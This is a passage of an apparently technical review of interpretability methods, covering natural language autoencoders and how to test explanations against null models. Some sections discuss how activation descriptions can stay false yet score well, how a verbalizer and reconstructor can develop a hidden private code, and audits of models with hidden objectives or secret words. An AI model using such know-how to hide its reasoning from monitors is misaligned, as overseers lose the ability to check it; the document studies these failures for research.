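where h̄ is the average activation. If the mean squared error is 0.12 and always guessing the average would give 0.40, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 from Claude's descriptions alone and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

Neither the reward nor the score measures whether a description is true. In early runs without Claude's descriptions, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the explained variance rose. A reconstructor can also score high without a description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave one the last 12 tokens of the original text instead, and it explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations.

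### Starting from false descriptions

In 2026, researchers retrained the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from altered versions of Claude's descriptions. They used the released code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With unaltered descriptions, their autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the original.

Two of the alterations added irrelevant content. In one, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions through metaphors, which should be harder to separate from the rest. The share of the verbalizer's descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned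 Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out the relevant features and then state something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbalizer's descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each for truth. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody knows what is true of the model's computation.

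| Starting descriptions | Explained variance before reinforcement learning | Explained variance after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction but corrected almost none of the text. After this training, 99.3% of the claims from the autoencoder that started from altered descriptions were still implausible. The autoencoder that started from ordinary descriptions became less accurate during the same training.

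Training removed the Carthage sentence but kept the falsehoods because only the falsehoods helped reconstruction. A sentence that is the same for every activation carries no information and uses up part of the 150-token limit. A false statement that varies with the text can carry as much information as a true one. Suppose the verbalizer says "about bread" for every text about dogs and "about dogs" for every text about bread. The reconstructor can learn to turn "bread" into the activation for dogs, and the error falls to zero. Swapping the two words back would then not increase the reward.

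Claude's falsehoods were still related to the text, whereas label randomization would have destroyed that relation by shuffling the descriptions among the texts. In this respect, the falsehoods resemble the fixed random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which a probe can learn. The result shows that the reconstruction score can't distinguish truth from systematic falsehood. It doesn't show that an autoencoder could reach 0.68 from descriptions unrelated to the text. Testing that would require a run with shuffled descriptions.

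Some true information also survived. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the fragment correctly, even when everything it said about that word was false. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which concerns the last token, matters far more to reconstruction than the others. The researchers confirmed this by training an autoencoder on Claude's final paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67. The figure of 99.3% therefore understates how much true information the text contained, since a claim that quoted the right word but misdescribed it evidently got little credit. Bazzani and Mossing's result with 12 tokens also suggests that the last few words account for much of the score.

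The experiment covers one small model, and even its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the researchers, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet its explained variance, 0.61, was lower than the small model's, so explained variance is a poor guide to accuracy across models too.

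Evidence conflicts on whether training usually makes descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) studied models from three other families and found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Reconstruction training did not make the text noticeably more truthful in either study.

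Bazzani and Mossing continued training for 50 steps with a second reward, based on a language model's check of each description against the text. The claims became substantially more accurate. The autoencoder became less sensitive to artificially inserted concepts but lost little on other tests. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague.

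### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain in general why reconstruction doesn't ensure that descriptions are true. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterizes what it does. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to build the right activation, the second can be true, false or absent without affecting the result. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

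The experiment with false descriptions supports this argument and extends it to claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld are mainly concerned with claims about the model's processing, which nobody can check against the text. Most of the false claims in the experiment were about the text itself, so even the part of a description that identifies an activation can be false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to whether claims are true. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the text's subject would produce the same order, because true claims about a text are usually the closest. They add that every deleted claim was about the text, so the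 test doesn't cover claims about what the model is doing.

Two studies of the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder measured how much single claims matter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into vectors and checked which vector was closest to the activation. The verbalizer's own description was closer than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

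Denamganaï concludes that the descriptions identify activations but barely separate true accounts from false ones. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If most of its specific claims are false, as they were in the retrained autoencoder for the same model, then changing a claim often replaces one falsehood with another, and neither version should consistently give a better reconstruction. The near-tie between original and altered descriptions shows that single claims have little influence on the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that true claims have no advantage over false ones.

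In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) avoids this problem by testing only whether changing a claim worsens the reconstruction. Of 1,517 specific claims, about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound, because a control detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the overall subject seems to matter much more than the specific details.

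A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their points. The explained variance fell only slightly, and Denamganaï's paraphrases had a similarly small effect. These tests rule out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on false meanings, because in the example with dogs and bread, a paraphrase about loaves would work as well as the original.

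A reconstructor that has never received the pair's descriptions can reveal such a code, because it has not learned the false meanings. Dingeto tried this on small models with artificial texts whose true content was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For the affected parts of the text, 53% to 89% of the claims influenced the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% influenced an independent one. True claims kept their influence. The released autoencoders may not have such codes, but the paraphrase tests can't rule them out.

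### Editing a description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions are connected to behaviour. They edited a description, ran the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two vectors. They then scaled this difference and added it to the studied model's activation at one token.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. When they steered the activation strongly enough toward the edited description, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time. Replacing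 the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description without adding the answer they hoped for. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

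Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but they do not accept that the experiment shows the state is a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. Adding the vector would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers.

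The steering experiments count against the idea that the words are arbitrary labels. If "bread" stood for dogs and "dogs" for bread, changing "bread" to "dogs" would push the model towards bread, and a reader would notice the mismatch. Steering could therefore distinguish the autoencoder trained from altered descriptions from the ordinary one, which the reconstruction scores of 0.68 and 0.70 can't do. The researchers who altered the descriptions report no steering test.

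Successful steering is weak evidence that the original description was true, because it mainly tests whether the reconstructor gives "penalty" its normal meaning, not whether the verbalizer was right to mention a reward. A better control than a random vector would be to insert "reward" into the description of an unrelated activation, change it to "penalty" and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions. If that worked equally well, the original success would not be evidence of what the first activation represented. The behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce the set-up through the public interface.

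Activations whose content a researcher has constructed provide more direct evidence about the verbalizer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of single words according to analogies such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the descriptions from the released verbalizers for four models included the expected answer, and almost none included the subtracted word. The answer appeared even more often in descriptions that contained neither of the two added words. The verbalizers' words therefore follow the directions of the activations, at least for simple concepts. This supports the claim that descriptions identify activations, but it doesn't test their claims about the model's reasoning.

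### Attributes that a model can't report from the text

A description can also be useful if it reveals information that the studied model encodes but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing looked for such information in Qwen3-8B, using three attributes that might help predict the next word but that a chat model has little practice reporting: the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a piece of prose (one of three between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of someone writing in English (one of nine). They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

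Qwen3-8B then predicted each attribute twice, once from the document and once from the verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight activations at random positions. Bazzani and Mossing repeated this with 32 wordings of the question so that the result wouldn't depend on one badly phrased prompt. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

By Li and colleagues' definition, this comes close to privileged information, because Qwen3-8B did worse when prompted with the text.

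Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text did contain the attributes, but Qwen3-8B couldn't extract them when asked. The result therefore doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires that the input text not reveal the information at all. For someone who only wants to know a blogger's age, giving the text to the stronger model is the better option. The descriptions could still help determine whether Qwen3-8B itself represents the age, which Opus 4.8 can't establish by reading the text.

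It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the activations. Qwen3-8B read eight descriptions for each position, 32 to 64 in all, compared with one document. The verbalizer is also a full language model and can make inferences. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger reader than Qwen3-8B, and may have learned from them to comment on period and style. For a fairer comparison, a copy of Qwen3-8B could be trained to write the same kind of description from the text, much as Bauer and colleagues did for activation oracles. But the scores rose steeply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, when Claude supplied no new descriptions, so imitation of Claude can't fully explain them.

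Later training didn't reliably help. Scores for the historical period fell after the first 100 steps even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information useful to an auditor when other information reduces reconstruction error more.

A stronger reader no longer helps when the descriptions can't contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what Qwen3-8B would have done without the hint. Scores did not improve after the first 100 steps, and none of their changes to the method raised them. They think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

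In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, it is also hard to separate the verbalizer's knowledge from information in the activation. The audited model had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although its training data didn't include those documents. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the same knowledge. An autoencoder trained from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show whether the activations alone were enough for the descriptions to name the study.

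Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran that kind of frozen test on open models. They applied autoencoders trained on the original models to Taboo versions of those models, each fine-tuned to hide a secret word. For the same prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. It named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned versions. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is identical for every version, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge could have revealed each version's secret word.

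## Choosing a null model and testing against it, 2021 to 2026

Blasi Núñez and colleagues could attribute the secret words to fine-tuning because they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which differed in little else. A fully random network lacks everything that training produced, from grammar to the scale of the activations, so if an explainer scores lower on it, any of these differences could be the reason. The check is too easy to pass when the null model removes too much, because almost any explainer will give different results for it. If the null model keeps too much, even an accurate explainer can fail, because the two models are alike in what it describes.

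*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null model "one of the most consequential decisions in this work". The paper tests whether models trained on biological data represent which genes regulate which others. Its weakest null shuffles the values in each coordinate of the gene vectors across genes. A stricter null keeps the vectors intact and shuffles the regulation labels, but only among gene pairs with similar joint activity and similar numbers of connections. If a result beats the weakest null but not the stricter one, the model may have learned only which genes tend to be active together.

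### Eight null models

The table lists the main choices for a studied model.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from the studied model suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Architecture, inputs, initial scale of the weights | Training had some effect | Too easy: a change in scale may be enough |
| Random weights with the learned mean and variance | Architecture, inputs, learned scale of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters | Too easy for specific claims: all learned content disappears at once |
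| Random layers with the learned embeddings | Whatever the word vectors encode | The layers add something to the word vectors | Too hard if the claim concerns the word vectors |
| One reset layer | Every other learned layer | The explanation depends on that layer | Too hard if a skip connection carries the signal past it |
| Shuffled training labels | Inputs, training procedure, anything learned from the inputs alone | The relation between inputs and labels matters | Too hard for simple features that a network may learn from any labels |
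| Rotated activations | All the information in the layer | Single units matter, not just the layer as a whole | Too hard for linear probes, which can undo the rotation |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | The property appeared later in training | Too hard if the model learned it early |
| Model trained for another task | Whatever both tasks require | The explanation depends on the task | Too hard if both tasks need the same features |

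The Pythia experiments showed that the choice among the three kinds of random weights matters. Heap and colleagues also cite work in which transformers with random layers learned surprising algorithms when only the embeddings were trained. If a null model keeps the learned embeddings, they should therefore stay fixed, because adapting them to the random layers would put learned content back into the model.

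*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, lists rotations among the nulls that need no more compute than one run of the model. But rotations are useless for testing a refitted linear probe. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the probe's weights are (2, 1), the output is 10. Rotating the activation by 90° gives (−4, 3), and a probe with weights (−1, 2) again outputs 10. A refitted probe can therefore reach the original accuracy under any rotation. Rotations are suitable for testing claims about single units, such as Network Dissection's concept detectors, and for frozen tests, where the explainer cannot adapt to the rotated activations.

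"Shuffled labels" can mean shuffling the studied model's training labels, which requires training a new model, or shuffling only the probe's labels. The second takes much less compute, but it tests whether the activations have any relation to the labels, and a random network's activations may well have one.

A null model can distort the comparison it is meant to support. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines circuits, sets of connections that supposedly produce a behaviour, and counts how often two defensible analyses lead to different claims. Across all circuit sizes, the claims differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the random circuits looked more stable. This happened because any random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touched all 156 components of the model and could lead to only one claim. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits were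 more stable. Their claims differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% or 38% for random circuits, depending on how finely the paper divided the claims. A claim that changes in 27% of pairs is still not reliable.

### Images in which a random network looks right

The test images can also make a check too hard. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. If a random network preserves the image well, its map will highlight the digit too, and the similarity between the two maps is no evidence against the explanation method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

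They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, and the map depends on both. To remove the influence of the task, they average over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that the image came from task t.

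Yona and Greenfeld's simplest example adds a second task to ordinary digit recognition. Half of the second task's pictures lack the bottom half of the digit, and the network has to recognize which ones. If both tasks are equally likely, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Even if guided backpropagation gives the same map for the ordinary trained network and the random one, the weighted average is not zero if the maps differ for the second task. Their example pictures show that these maps do differ.

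The causal argument is weaker than the examples, because running both networks on the same image already removes the influence of how that image was chosen. The result may still not generalize, since a method may produce similar explanations for a trained and a random network on one task but different ones on another.

Yona and Greenfeld then built images with two objects. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the object from one of two groups of classes, which it did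 with about 77% accuracy. For the espresso and baboon, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random ResNet-18 and of a pretrained one without fine-tuning covered both photographs.

Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 checks, but it did as well as the gradient in these tests. The tests are more informative than checking only whether a map changes, because the task determines which object a correct map should highlight. However, the evidence is example pictures, without measured similarities.

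The result can be consistent with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class. A network trained only to name shapes can learn early filters that suppress digits, and guided backpropagation shows what those filters let through. All classes in a network share the same filters, so the method can distinguish two networks trained on different tasks and still fail to explain why one network preferred one class to another.

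Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization check may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. They suggest comparing methods on particular tasks, including artificial ones, rather than ruling a method out altogether.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, they compared activity during the photographs with activity during rest.

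With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, the analysis found active clusters in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass this threshold by chance. The clusters disappeared when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, even with the permitted error rate relaxed from 5% to 25%. Of 260 comparable studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 reported no such correction.

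Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's token vectors. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random BERT retains information about the text. The average still reflects which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews. Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations that arise by chance, but given enough sentences, it does not remove this correlation between the average and sentiment. Testing whether training contributed anything therefore requires comparing the trained BERT with random ones instead of with guessing.

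### Ranking the trained network among random ones

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a score T, such as probe accuracy, creates B null models, and refits the explainer on each by the same recipe. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (1 + B)

If a probe scores 0.84 on the trained network and between 0.70 and 0.80 on 19 random ones, then p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one of the random networks had scored 0.85 instead, p would be 2/20 = 0.10. With 99 random networks, three of which scored at least 0.84, p would be 4/100 = 0.04.

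The added 1 counts the studied network itself. If that network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 19 null models, the minimum is 0.05, so p < 0.05 requires at least 20 (1/21 ≈ 0.048).

Méloux and colleagues write that no dead-salmon results can remain if the null models are fully random. This claim is slightly too strong, since up to one random network in 20 would still pass the test at the 5% level.

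The first version of the paper, from December 2025, applied the test to three probing tasks with 20 null models each. For sentiment, probed on 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from random BERTs. With 20 null models, a single random network that matches the trained one raises p to 2/21 ≈ 0.095, so the result doesn't mean that most random networks matched the trained one. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers. For parts of speech, probed on 500 sentences, only the middle layers remained significant.

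The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M. Here the null models had random layers but kept the learned embeddings, which already predicted location much better than guessing. The random layers made location harder to predict, with an explained variance of about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers made it slightly easier, so by the final layers the trained model predicted location clearly better than the null models. If the embeddings had been random too, the trained model could have done better even if its layers added nothing.

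The test can't detect a difference that the score doesn't measure. Heap and colleagues' description scores might well fail to separate a trained Pythia from random ones, even though the latents differ in token entropy. So a high p-value is not evidence that two sets of explanations are alike.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) shows how to compare explanations directly using several null models. It applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network and to five versions with random weights. The random networks' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's maps. If an explanation depended only on the input, these two similarities would be equal. The comparison also avoids some of the noise problems raised in the dispute over similarity measures, because equally strong noise in all the maps lowers both similarities.

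The paper compares similarities across 50 forecasts at a time, so its p-values can be very small even with only five random networks. Those p-values support a claim about other forecasts, not about other random networks. If the networks were ranked by their average similarity to the rest, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6 (about 0.17).

### How large the difference is

A p-value shows only how rarely a random network would do as well as the trained one, so a tester can also report an effect size to show how much better the trained one does. The effect size is usually the trained network's score minus the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. If the random networks in the probe example average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the trained network's 0.84 is 3 standard deviations above their average. Guessing on 1,000 balanced sentences averages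 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the same score is about 21 standard deviations above guessing. Méloux and colleagues also found that effect sizes shrank substantially when they replaced guessing with random networks as the null model.

Standardized effects can also make a small difference look large. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained each variant of an autoencoder with 13 seeds. Two variants had explained variances of 0.828 and 0.846, a difference few users would consider important, but the standardized effect was 16.5 because the standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.001. Researchers should therefore report the raw difference and the spread of the null scores alongside any standardized effect.

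The spread across null models also leaves out variation between training runs. The null models differ in their random weights, but there is usually just one trained network, so the test can't show whether another training run would have produced the same result.

### Testing thousands of latents

Testing every latent in a dictionary creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. At the 5% level, a dictionary of 32,768 latents would yield about 1,638 false positives even if training had contributed nothing to any latent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.0000015. A tester who computes p-values by ranking against null models would need at least 655,359 of them to reach that threshold.

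A formula can give very small p-values without any null models. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses one, with a Bonferroni correction, to look for neurons tied to single concepts in models of tabular data. The formula assumes that scores are independent across neurons, which is doubtful for neurons in the same network. The test also checks only whether a neuron prefers a concept, and a neuron in a random network could prefer one too.

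A tester with few null models can instead record the highest score of any latent in each null dictionary. With 19 null models, a latent from the trained model passes at the 5% level if it beats all 19 maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole dictionary to 5%. The number of null models needed no longer depends on the number of latents. With ordinary description scores, however, probably no latent would pass, because latents in random networks that respond to a single word score close to 1. The score would have to favour latents that respond to many different words and still fit their descriptions.

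Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than a Bonferroni correction because it limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, rather than the chance of having any. The usual procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 · k/m, and accepts every latent up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. For five latents with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

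Bennett and colleagues also warn against choosing voxels for their high values and then reporting those values as if the voxels had been chosen independently. A researcher who reports the best of 12 layers should also take the best of 12 layers from every null model. Nalagatla and colleagues did the equivalent for dimensions, running a new search for the best one in the random models.

### The cost of refitting

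Méloux and colleagues say that these tests need not take much compute, since 20 null models are enough and methods applied after training don't require retraining the studied model. This is right for a linear probe. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same formula with 999 null models, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Its null models are rewired versions of a known gene regulatory network, and the explanations stay fixed, so nothing needs retraining.

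Large learned explainers are much harder to refit many times. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, so 20 refits would take 10 billion tokens for a single layer, and describing and scoring the latents would take further compute. Shuffling the training labels requires even more, because every null model then needs a full training run, which is infeasible for a large language model.

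Testers can save some of this work by stopping early. If they plan to use 19 null models and the first scores as well as the trained network, p can't end up below 0.10, so the other 18 can't make the result significant at the 5% level. Testers can also reuse stored activations to estimate, with little compute, how much a score would vary with other inputs, although this doesn't replace new random networks.

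The ranking test is too coarse to be useful with very few null models. Nalagatla and colleagues used one random seed, so the test could never give a p-value below 0.5, yet the gap they found on Qwen is hard to dismiss. Testers can get a finer test by assuming that null scores follow a bell curve. If five random networks averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a trained score of 0.80 would have a p-value below 0.001. Five values are too few to check the assumption, so testers should also report the individual scores.

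### Several explanations can beat the same null

Rejecting the null shows that the explainer scores better on the trained network than expected on random networks, but other explanations might pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem. They call a task identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations answers the chosen questions best, ignoring differences that don't matter for the purpose.

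Their example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting the units outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays correct. The circuit with only A passes, as do the one with only B and the one with both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit with both units, even though it is the only complete description. It also gives no basis for choosing between the other two, because the network treats A and B identically.

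All three circuits would beat random networks that don't reproduce the input. More null models would lower their p-values equally, and more data would only make the estimate of the tie more precise. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale, since Paulo and Belrose trained them on one layer and got different dictionaries.

Other interventions can break the tie in the small network. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0 and fails. The reverse intervention eliminates the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. When one of the permitted explanations is exactly right, adding such tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set, instead of an arbitrary member, until someone finds tests that separate them. In this network,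 the report would say that either unit is sufficient. In large networks, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.
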